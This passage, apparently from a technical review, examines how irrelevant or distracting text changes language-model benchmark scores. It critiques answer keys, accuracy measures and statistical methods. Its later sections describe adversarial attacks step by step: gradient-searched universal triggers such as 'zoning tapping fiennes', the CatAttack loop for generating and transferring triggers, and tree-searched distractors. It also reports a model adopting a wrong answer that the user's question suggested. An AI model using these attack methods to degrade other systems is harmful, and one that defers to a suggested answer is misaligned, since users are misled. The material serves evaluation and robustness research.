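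Some of the published examples probably shouldn't have passed. One asks how drinking coffee affects growth, and the answer marked correct is that it doesn't. The added text describes studies suggesting that too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and so affect growth. This is evidence against the marked answer, which, as with the false sentence about Munich, stays correct only if the task is to answer from general knowledge. Another example asks, "Are all stars stars?" On its own, this is a tautology, so the answer is yes. After a remark that some brown dwarfs don't qualify as true stars, it reads more like a question about whether everything that looks like a star is one, and o1-mini answered no.

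Huang and colleagues also had five computer science students check 800 pairs of questions, 200 from each of four datasets. The students judged that the answer stayed the same in 91.0% of the pairs from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and in 94.0% to 99.0% of the pairs from each of the other three datasets. They gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of solving the questions blind, so these figures are probably too high.

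Even so, faulty questions can't explain most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 85.7% to 22.0%. If 9% of the altered questions were faulty, its accuracy on the rest was at most 24.2%. About three quarters of the altered questions would have to be faulty to explain the whole drop.

A better prompt would show the judge the options and ask it to solve each version separately, without mentioning distraction. But a judge that solves the questions can itself be distracted. It would then report that the answer had changed, and the tester would throw out the very items that distract models. It is safer to have a model flag doubtful items and let people decide whether to keep them. Judges also differ widely in strictness. The one in *Lost in the Noise* removed 2.7% of items, while the one in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rejected 88%. The texts were different, but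 a statement that items "passed a model check" means little without the prompt and some human answers for comparison.

### How people handle irrelevant information

Psychologists have long studied irrelevant details in word problems, with mixed results. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the pupils have to say how many finish. The altered version adds that the contestants come from 10 countries, which leaves the answer at 436. Each pupil solved problems of both kinds, with the stories and numbers balanced across versions of the test.

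Hickendorff expected the extra number to make the problems harder, especially for younger pupils, but found no difference in any grade. This is evidence against the idea that pupils simply use every number they see. It may also mean that the distractors were weak, because pupils have little reason to subtract a number of countries from a number of cyclists.

Irrelevant information does seem to affect children with attention problems. Marzocchi, Cornoldi and colleagues (2002), in *The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on Arithmetic Problem Solving*, compared 20 children whose teachers rated them as inattentive with 20 others of similar IQ. The two groups did equally well on four problems that contained only essential information. On eight problems with irrelevant information, the inattentive children chose the wrong procedure more often, whether the extra text came at the beginning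 or the end. In a second experiment with 37 children, irrelevant words disturbed the inattentive group more than irrelevant numbers did.

Fiorillo, Marzocchi and Passolunghi (2005), in *Selective Effect of Inhibition*, found that irrelevant words hindered children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder more, while irrelevant numbers hindered children with learning difficulties in arithmetic more.

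Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies that include one by Hoyer and colleagues (1979) and one by Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999), *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*. The 1999 study doesn't directly show that irrelevant information lowers accuracy, because it never compared problems with and without irrelevant details. It followed 15 poor and 18 good problem solvers, chosen from 300 Italian fourth graders and matched on vocabulary. The children listened to 12 problems and recalled the important information in each, then solved them from a written copy.

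| Average per child | Poor problem solvers | Good problem solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant details recalled | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant details recalled | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Problems solved, out of 12 | 2.5 | 8.8 |

In a later session the children underlined the relevant parts of new written problems. The poor solvers marked 95% of the relevant information and the good solvers 99%. The poor solvers also marked 31% of the irrelevant information and the good solvers 21%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Passolunghi and colleagues conclude that the poor solvers could mostly tell what was relevant but had trouble keeping the rest out of memory.

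Human answers are therefore good evidence about a question, but much weaker evidence about a model. If people do equally well on both versions and a model does much worse on the altered one, the question is probably sound and the model is at fault. If people do worse too, their wrong answers should show whether they found a second reading or just lost track. Even when people and a model have similar scores, their errors may have different causes. A child may forget part of a problem heard once, whereas a model has the whole text in its prompt. Test conditions also matter, as in the garden-path experiment, where people could not look back at the sentence. People's mistakes also don't change the correct answer. If half of Hickendorff's pupils had subtracted the 10 countries, the number of cyclists who finished the race would still be 436.

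## Measuring how much distraction changes the answers

Even with a sound answer key, a tester has to choose how to measure accuracy. This choice can affect the score more than the distractors do. For example, one set of answers to GSM-IC has an accuracy of 72.4% by one measure and 6.0% by another.

### Counting versions or counting questions

Both figures come from Shi and colleagues. Suppose a test has $N$ original questions, and question $i$ has $n_i$ distracted versions. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Micro accuracy counts every version separately:

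$$A_{\text{micro}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Macro accuracy gives credit for a question only if the model answers every version of it correctly:

$$A_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j c_{ij}.$$

If a model gets all four versions of one question right and three of the four versions of another, its micro accuracy is 87.5% and its macro accuracy is 50%.

Macro accuracy can fall but not rise as the tester adds versions of a question, because each one is another chance to fail. If a model errs independently on each version with probability 5%, it gets all 40 versions of a question right with probability $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. Its micro accuracy is 95% however many versions there are. But if a model failed every version of one question in twenty and no version of the others, both measures would be 95%. The gap between them therefore depends on the number of versions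 and on how much the errors cluster on particular questions.

The sample of GSM-IC that Shi and colleagues tested has 4,000 items from 100 problems, or about 40 versions of each. If code-davinci-002 had made its errors independently, at the same rate on every problem, a micro accuracy of 72.4% would have given a macro accuracy of about 0.0002%. The actual macro accuracy was 6.0%, which shows that the errors were clustered. The model answered every version of six problems correctly. On the other 94, it failed about 12 versions in 40 on average, assuming equal numbers of versions. Macro accuracy would be the same if it had failed only one version of each of those 94 problems, so it doesn't show how many versions the model failed.

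| Model and prompting method | Micro | Macro | Normalised micro |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 72.4% | 6.0% | 76.2% |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 68.4% | 9.0% | 85.4% |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 77.5% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 76.3% | 5.0% | 94.2% |

Least-to-most prompting tells the model to break a problem into simpler ones first. With this method, the two models had almost the same micro accuracy, but code-davinci-002 solved every version of 18 problems and text-davinci-003 did so for only 5, so the errors of text-davinci-003 were evidently spread over more problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, text-davinci-003 solved every version of more problems than code-davinci-002, but the difference was three problems in a hundred and could easily be chance.

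Macro accuracies from tests with different numbers of versions are not comparable. Even within GSM-IC, code-davinci-002 scored 10.2% on the on-topic sentences alone and 33.0% on the off-topic ones, both above its overall 6.0%, because each group has fewer versions. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing a number $k$ and reporting the chance that $k$ randomly chosen versions of a question are all answered correctly. If the model got $c$ of $n$ versions right, this is

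$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model answers 38 of a question's 40 versions correctly, the chance that it is right on all of $k=5$ randomly drawn versions is 76%, whereas macro accuracy would give the question zero. Macro accuracy also needs a control, because forty harmless rewordings would produce some failures too. Only the difference in accuracy between the distracting and harmless versions is due to distraction.

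Normalised accuracy divides either measure by $A_0$, the accuracy on the original questions:

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A}{A_0}.$$

Normalised accuracy is meant to separate a model's robustness from its general ability, and it can change the ranking of models. In the chain-of-thought results, code-davinci-002 has higher micro accuracy than text-davinci-003 but lower normalised accuracy, because its baseline accuracy, $A_0$, was 95.0% rather than 80.0%. Any error in $A_0$ also affects the normalised score. The 95.0% was probably too high, since the chosen problems were unusually easy for these methods, and this makes the model look more distractible than it was. Guessing also distorts the score on multiple-choice questions. A model that falls from 50% to 25% with four options has a normalised accuracy of 50%, although it may now be doing no better than chance.

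### Gains and losses that cancel out

All of these measures can miss a large effect if a distractor makes some questions harder and others easier. Zhang and colleagues proposed two metrics that don't have this weakness. Let $s_{i0}$ be the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly on its own, and $s_{ij}$ the chance when irrelevant text $j$ is present. With $M$ such texts, the average change for the question is

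$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}.$$

Instability is the average size of this change, whatever its direction:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

For worst-tail degradation, the tester sorts the questions from the greatest fall to the greatest rise, takes the first $m$, usually a tenth of them, and averages their falls:

$$W = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}.$$

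Suppose a test has ten questions. A distractor lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.4 on one question, raises it from 0.3 to 0.8 on another, and leaves the other eight unchanged. The mean change is 0, so average accuracy does not reflect the distractor's effect. Instability is (0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.10. The worst tenth is the one question where the chance fell, so worst-tail degradation is 0.50.

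Worst-tail degradation averages over the irrelevant texts for each question and focuses on the questions with the largest drops. It doesn't search for harmful wording, so it doesn't measure the worst case an attacker could find. Both metrics can also miss some sensitivity. If one text raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the two changes cancel within $\Delta_i$ before the formula takes the absolute value. A tester who cares about particular distractors should calculate the change for each one separately.

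### Pseudo-words in front of four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues applied these metrics to eight models in July 2026. They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; GPQA-Diamond, a small set of difficult science questions that supplied only 190; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder still; and SimpleQA Verified, which asks for short facts. They placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before each question, in ten different versions. Each model answered every question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, twice for each version. Another model graded the answers. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting (more reasoning reduces the effect).

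Each table cell gives the change in average accuracy, then instability, then worst-tail degradation for the worst tenth, all in percentage points. The second and third figures are corrected for sampling noise.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HLE | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 4.9 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 6.2 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 3.1 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
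| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 5.6 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 1.0 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 3.0 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 1.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 2.5 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 1.2 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
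| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 13.6 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 3.1 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models without reasoning, and its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. The highest instability was 13.6, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, where the pseudo-words raised its average accuracy by 8.5 points. The highest worst-tail degradation was 53.2, for Mistral Large 3 on the same benchmark. A low figure doesn't always indicate robustness, because a model that is rarely right has little accuracy to lose. GPT-4.1, for example, was right only 3.8% of the time on HLE.

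Putting pseudo-words in front of ordinary-looking questions made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as second in its group in the 2018–19 Champions League, but named Napoli when the pseudo-words were added. Another question asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. The model first chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but gave the correct answer, E, when the pseudo-words were added.

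### Finding the noise floor

Some of this movement would appear even if the pseudo-words had no effect, because a model that samples its answers at random often gets a different number right in two sets of 20. This has little effect on the average change, since chance gains and losses mostly cancel. It inflates instability, which counts both gains and losses as positive, and worst-tail degradation, which selects the questions where chance lowered the score most.

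If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average because of sampling error. A benchmark made up of such questions would therefore show an instability of 12.5 points even with no distraction. Halving this error takes about 80 answers per condition. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add no noise, so the noise floor has to be estimated for each combination of model and benchmark.

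Zhang and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap, which means drawing repeatedly from data already collected:

1. For each question, take the 20 answers given without pseudo-words.
2. Draw 20 answers from these at random, with replacement, as a pretend baseline.
3. Draw ten pairs from the same 20 answers, as pretend results for the ten versions of the pseudo-words.
4. Calculate instability and worst-tail degradation from the pretend data.
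5. Repeat 1,000 times and average. The averages are the noise floors, to be subtracted from the measured values.

Most of the measured degradation can come from chance rather than distraction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's worst-tail degradation on GPQA was 26.1 points before correction, and subtracting the noise floor of 18.4 points leaves 7.7.

Subtracting a noise floor is a rough correction, and Zhang and colleagues say that it does not give an unbiased estimate. If accuracy on a question truly falls by 50 points, chance will make the fall look larger about as often as smaller, so the subtraction makes the result too low. The figures for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA show something of this kind. Its average accuracy changed by 2.1 points, so the average size of the changes must be at least 2.1, but its corrected instability is only 1.2. The correction can also subtract too little. A model that gets a question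 right 95% of the time will answer it correctly 20 times out of 20 in 36% of cases, and the bootstrap then treats the question as free of noise.

In a second method, the researchers split each question's answers into two halves, using one to find the worst-affected tenth of questions and the other to measure their losses, so that the same chance variation would not affect both steps. This estimate is higher than the corrected figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, it is 61.7 points instead of 53.2. If anything, it is still too low, because using only half the answers to choose the questions will sometimes pick the wrong ones. The large losses in the tail are real, but their size is uncertain. A tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions, and the 95% interval runs from 40.0 to 74.8 points.

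Making a model deterministic does not solve the problem. For the GSM-IC results above, Shi and colleagues took the most probable next token at every step, which removes the randomness but in effect rounds each probability to 0 or 1. On a true-or-false question, if the chance of the right answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the model appears to switch from always right to always wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the randomness setting for this reason, and gives an example where this triples the variation between questions. If a multiple-choice test needs no written working and the model's probabilities are available, recording the probability of the correct option directly is better.

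### Different models, different questions

Zhang and colleagues found almost no connection between the questions that pseudo-words affected in one model and those they affected in another. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between the changes in two models was 0.00. On MMLU-Pro, two models' lists of the 50 worst-affected questions, a tenth of the total, had about eight questions in common, compared with the five expected by chance.

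Noise can hide a correlation, so the researchers split each model's answers in half and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other. The correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. With data that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22, so the lack of agreement between models is probably real.

For search results, by contrast, Amiraz and colleagues found moderate agreement between models about which passages were most distracting. A passage that suggests a wrong answer can mislead many models, but the effect of pseudo-words, which suggest no answer, presumably depends on details of the individual model. Whatever the reason, a tester can't assume that pseudo-words will cause different models to fail on the same questions.

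It is also hard to predict which questions will change. In GPT-5.4, the ambiguity of a question's wording, as rated by three other models, had no connection with the size or direction of the change. Questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong tended to change more, but this uncertainty didn't predict whether they would improve. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was at first as high as 0.66, but both were calculated partly from the same answers, so chance affected them together. When the researchers used separate answers for each, the correlation dropped to 0.21.

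GPT-5.4 was also unstable with more natural text: random web pages, random real tokens, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The conversation produced the most instability, perhaps because it looked most like the task. The different kinds of text affected overlapping sets of questions, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Length also changed which questions were affected. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect, but the changes they caused correlated at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens.

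### Questions are a sample

The noise floor covers variation between runs on a fixed set of questions. It says nothing about whether another set would have given the same result, and that is usually what a reader wants to know. Miller recommends treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ unrelated questions right, the standard error, which is the typical distance between this share and the true one, is

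$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured value in about 95% of samples. For 80% accuracy on 100 questions, this interval is 80 plus or minus 8 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that some evaluations report only the spread between repeated runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the questions.

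Matched pairs help a great deal, because a question that is hard without the distractor is usually hard with it. The tester should therefore calculate the change for each question first, and then the standard error of those changes. Suppose a model answers 500 questions once in each condition and its accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. If the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 8.1 points to a gain of 2.1. Now suppose the records show that 30 questions went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The standard error of the paired change is

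$$\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{30+15-\frac{(30-15)^2}{500}} \approx 0.013,$$

and the interval runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a loss of 0.4. The same answers now show a fall.

Repeating each question reduces the error further. Wang gives typical figures for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain should be at least as large when comparing a model with itself.

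Versions of the same question are not independent, however. If the 4,000 items in the GSM-IC sample were independent, the standard error of the 72.4% would be 0.7 points. If all the versions of a problem succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only 100 observations, and the standard error would be 4.5 points. The right value is somewhere in between, and a tester can estimate it from the data with a formula for clustered standard errors. Miller found that on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. A tester can also account for this dependence with a bootstrap that resamples whole questions with all their versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases.

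### Testing the GSM-Symbolic results again

In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested irrelevant clauses and also compared the original GSM8K problems with variants in which only the names and numbers differed. Nearly all their models did worse on the variants. Part of their evidence was that 21 of 25 models had an original score more than one standard deviation from their average on the variants, usually above it. But chance alone produces a gap that large about a third of the time. The 5,000 variants also come from the same 100 problems, and the original score is based on one attempt at each.

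*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reports a new test of 20 of the models, all with public weights. The analysis uses a model of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + u_t,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $v$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ allows each problem $t$ to have its own difficulty. The researchers wanted to know whether $\beta_1$ differs from zero. To find out, they refitted the equation 2,000 times for each language model, resampling whole problems each time.

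Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Phi-2 had by far the largest, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%. Gemma-2-9b-it fell from 86.0% to 82.6%, well within the variation that a different choice of 100 problems might produce. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those four may have scored differently only because they made more arithmetic mistakes.

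A further correction is needed because 20 tests at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. The researchers used the Holm method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Only phi-2's result remained significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026) similarly argues in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that rankings need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

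Despite these results, changing names and numbers quite likely lowers accuracy slightly across models. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and eight results were significant, when only one would be expected by chance. The models are related and answered the same problems, so this is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an earlier check, accounted for the relationships between models by taking one from each of seven families. It found only weak evidence of a fall, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest. The new test's 100 problems are too few to settle the question for most individual models, and it covers only older models with at most 27 billion parameters.

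The new test left out GSM-NoOp's irrelevant-clause items, so its results are not evidence against the losses reported there. The earlier check included them, and all 25 models did significantly worse on them than on the original problems. Drops of 15 to 60 points are too large to be explained by the choice of 100 problems. But the significance test relies on scores that assume the answer key is correct, so it can't be used to determine whether the drops come from distraction or from errors in the key.

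### What to report

A reader can judge a test of distraction if the results include the following:

- **The design.** Give the number of original questions, the number of distracted versions of each, the number of answers per version, the randomness setting and the complete prompt.
- **The average effect.** Give accuracy on the original questions, with neutral filler and with the distractor. Add the paired difference and a 95% interval that treats all versions of a question as one cluster.
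- **Gains and losses.** Say how many questions improved and how many got worse, since a small net change can hide both.
- **Consistency.** If macro accuracy appears, state the number of versions and give the same measure for harmless rewordings.
- **Instability and worst-tail degradation.** Print the raw value beside the noise floor, and say how many questions are in the tail.
- **The number of comparisons.** List every model and type of distractor tested, including those that showed nothing, and correct the p-values for the total.
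- **A margin for "no effect".** Anyone who wants to call a distractor harmless should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, and then show that the whole interval falls short of it.
- **The individual results.** With a file of every answer, other people can redo the analysis. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, turns such a file into confidence intervals and corrected comparisons.

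## Crafted attacks and how to compare them with ordinary distractors

An attacker can try many wordings and publish only those that cause errors. Some of the resulting loss in accuracy comes from the kind of text the attacker uses, and some comes from this selection. A fair comparison with ordinary distractors has to separate the two effects. One of the earliest studies of distracting text did so, but later studies often have not.

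### Sentences added to a reading test

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of passages from SQuAD. For example, given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their software replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", then turned the altered question into a statement with a made-up answer: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The statement is about a different company and a different market, so the original answer stays correct. Five crowdworkers separately corrected the grammar of each sentence, and three others removed any version that was ungrammatical or contradicted the original answer, leaving up to five versions per question.

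In one method, Jia and Liang tried all of these sentences on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer, which makes it a crafted attack. In the other, they picked a sentence at random, without testing any on the model. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score was 75.4 on the original passages, 46.6 with a random sentence and 36.4 with the worst one. A random sentence therefore accounts for 28.8 of the 39.0 points lost with the worst one, or nearly three quarters.

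They also ran a search that ignored grammar. It began with ten random common words and repeatedly replaced each one with whichever candidate word lowered the model's expected score the most. The candidates included every word in the question. The table gives average scores for the four models used in this experiment. In the last column, each model reads text selected to fool one of the other three.

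| Added text | Model used for selection | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Random approved sentence | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Worst of up to five approved sentences | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| Ten words found by search | 6.7 | 51.0 |

The ten-word gibberish severely reduced the performance of the model it was built to attack, but it affected the other models less than a readable sentence picked at random did.

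People who took the same test scored 92.6 without an added sentence, 89.2 with a random one and 79.5 with the worst of up to five. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary slips, because a group that answers five versions of a question will probably get one wrong even if all five are easy. The errors support this explanation, since when people went wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the models.

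### People and gradients

Other researchers asked people to search for attacks. *longhorns at DADC 2022* describes a team of linguists who fooled a question-answering model with 62% of the questions they submitted to a competition. The team first ran pilot tests to find out which tricks worked, and sometimes skipped passages that looked unpromising. The 62% therefore measures how good the team was at fooling this model, not how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

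Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, automated the search for triggers. Their method starts with a meaningless phrase, such as "the the the", in front of every input in a batch. Inside the model, each token is represented by a vector, a list of numbers. Let $e_i$ be the vector of the token at position $i$ of the trigger, $V$ the set of vectors for all the tokens the model knows, and $L$ the average loss for the answer the attacker wants. The method looks for the replacement that solves

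$$\min_{e'\in V}\;(e'-e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}L .$$

The product estimates how much the loss would change if $e'$ replaced $e_i$, so the software can rank the whole vocabulary without running the model on every word. It then tests the best candidates on the model, keeps those that work and repeats the process with another batch.

In one search, Wallace and colleagues found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews reduced a model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They excluded opinion words such as "amazing" because these could change what the review says.

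Their best-known result is less convincing as a case of distraction. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the front of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on pairs where that sentence originally followed from the first. But "nobody" in front of "a man is sleeping" could easily be read as a clumsy negation, in which case the sentence no longer follows and the model was right to change its answer.

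### How CatAttack works

CatAttack, the method that produced the remark about sleeping cats, needs no gradients. Rajeev and colleagues ran it in five steps:

1. Sample 2,000 maths problems and drop the 382 that DeepSeek V3 gets wrong. This leaves 1,618.
2. Show GPT-4o a problem, its correct answer and any earlier failed attempts, and ask it to add misleading text before or after the problem. GPT-4o also reviews its own draft to check that the problem is unchanged.
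3. Give the result to DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than the reasoning model that is the real target.
4. Have a judge model compare V3's answer with the answer key. If V3 was right, return to step 2, up to a limit of 20 attempts.
5. Try the successful additions on the reasoning model, DeepSeek R1.

V3 gave a wrong answer to 574 of the altered problems, or 35%. R1 failed 114 of those 574, or 20%. The researchers then checked R1's failures by hand. About 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and in about 80% of these, R1's answer differed from the answer the researchers worked out themselves. That leaves

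$$114 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 55$$

problems, or 3.4% of the 1,618. The 40% that had changed meaning had all passed GPT-4o's review of its own work, so that review was a poor filter.

Even the 35% on V3 is hard to interpret, because V3 had up to 20 chances to fail each problem. If a model errs independently with probability $p$ on every attempt, the chance of at least one error in $k$ attempts is

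$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

With $k=20$, an error rate of 2.2% per attempt is enough to produce at least one failure on 35% of problems. V3 had failed 19% of the original 2,000 problems on its first attempt, so it was probably unreliable on some that it got right. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so chance alone would need a higher average rate than 2.2% to produce this result. Rajeev and colleagues report no run with 20 harmless additions, which would have shown how many of the 574 failures to expect anyway. They also don't report how often R1 failed the same problems without any addition.

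One of the three printed examples of errors is actually a correct answer. In the problem, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. With the added question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", the model's answer for Bob's weight changed from 171.43 to 160. If $B$ is Bob's weight and $J$ is Jim's, then $B-3J=B/4$, so $J=B/4$. Since $B+J=200$, Bob weighs 160 pounds, and the answer key was presumably wrong.

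### The tripled error rate

Rajeev and colleagues next looked for additions that would work on any problem. They chose three: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact about cats, and the question about 175. People made the final choice, and the published code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, comes with instructions to review the generated additions and pick the best ones. The researchers then tested the three additions on another 225 problems, a sensible step because new problems keep chance successes from the search out of the results.

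The table shows each model's error rate as a multiple of its rate on the unaltered problems. It assumes that the paper numbers the triggers in the same order in its examples and results.

| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The paper's abstract describes the result as an increase of more than 300%, but R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeats the larger figure in its subheading, "Three simple sentences cause 300 percent more errors".

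The comparison itself has a more serious fault. The 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail. The 1.5% is its average error rate for a single attempt, estimated from ten runs of each problem. If the triggers had no effect and R1's errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in three attempts would be

$$1-0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%.$$

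This is almost exactly the reported result. The same is true of the distilled model, a smaller one trained on R1's outputs. It failed 8.00% of the problems with at least one trigger, which was 2.83 times its baseline, implying a baseline of about 2.8%. Three independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one error on 8.2% of problems.

The agreement doesn't prove that the triggers do nothing. If R1 always failed the same few problems, three attempts would produce no more failures than one, and the expected failure rate if the triggers had no effect would still be 1.5%. The right baseline is between 1.5% and 4.4%, and the researchers could have calculated it from their ten runs of each unaltered problem. If R1 got $c$ of the ten runs right, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen runs is wrong is $1-\binom{c}{3}/\binom{10}{3}$. Averaging this over the 225 problems would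 give a baseline with as many chances to fail as the test with triggers.

The results for single triggers are a fairer test because they compare one attempt with one attempt. They suggest that the question about 175 and the savings advice may do some harm, but they offer little evidence that the cat fact does. According to the abstract, the cat fact more than doubles the chance of an error, yet the multiples in the results are 1.0 and 1.24. Even a doubling is uncertain with only 225 problems, because an error rate of 1.5% is three or four failures and 3.0% is about seven. Repeated runs reduce the noise within each problem but don't add new problems. With one answer per problem and different problems in each condition, a tester would need about 1,500 problems per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.5% to 3.0%.

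The question about 175 is also an odd distractor because it proposes an answer. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found a length of 61. With the question added, it wrote that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175" and answered 175. This looks more like deference to the user than a failure to ignore irrelevant text.

A later conference version used more models and 1,000 problems from GSM8K. Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* reports that some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. That percentage means little without the baseline error rate, because rises from 0.1% to 0.8% and from 5% to 40% are both 700% increases.

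### Longer responses

Triggers can also make a model's response longer, which adds expense and delay even when the answer is right. On the geometry problem, R1's response grew from 2,346 to 16,420 tokens. The next table shows the share of responses that exceeded the original response's length by each factor.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42% | 33% | 15% |
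| DeepSeek R1 | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| o1 | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| o3-mini | 17% | 6% | 3% |

Reasoning models often write responses of very different lengths to the same problem, so some of these would have been longer anyway. The existing data could easily be used to count how often the original response was more than 1.5 times as long as the one with the trigger. If triggers had no effect on length, this should happen about as often as the reverse. Rajeev and colleagues don't give that count, so the table can't show how much of the extra writing the triggers caused.

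### Natural text found by tree search

CatAttack's triggers are short and have to work on any problem. In *Adaptive Distraction*, Huang and colleagues wrote new text for each question. One of their questions is "Where does it never ever stop raining?", and the correct option is that no such place exists. The added sentences, which could appear in a travel article, mention a city known for overcast skies and tropical regions with frequent rain. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, chose England.

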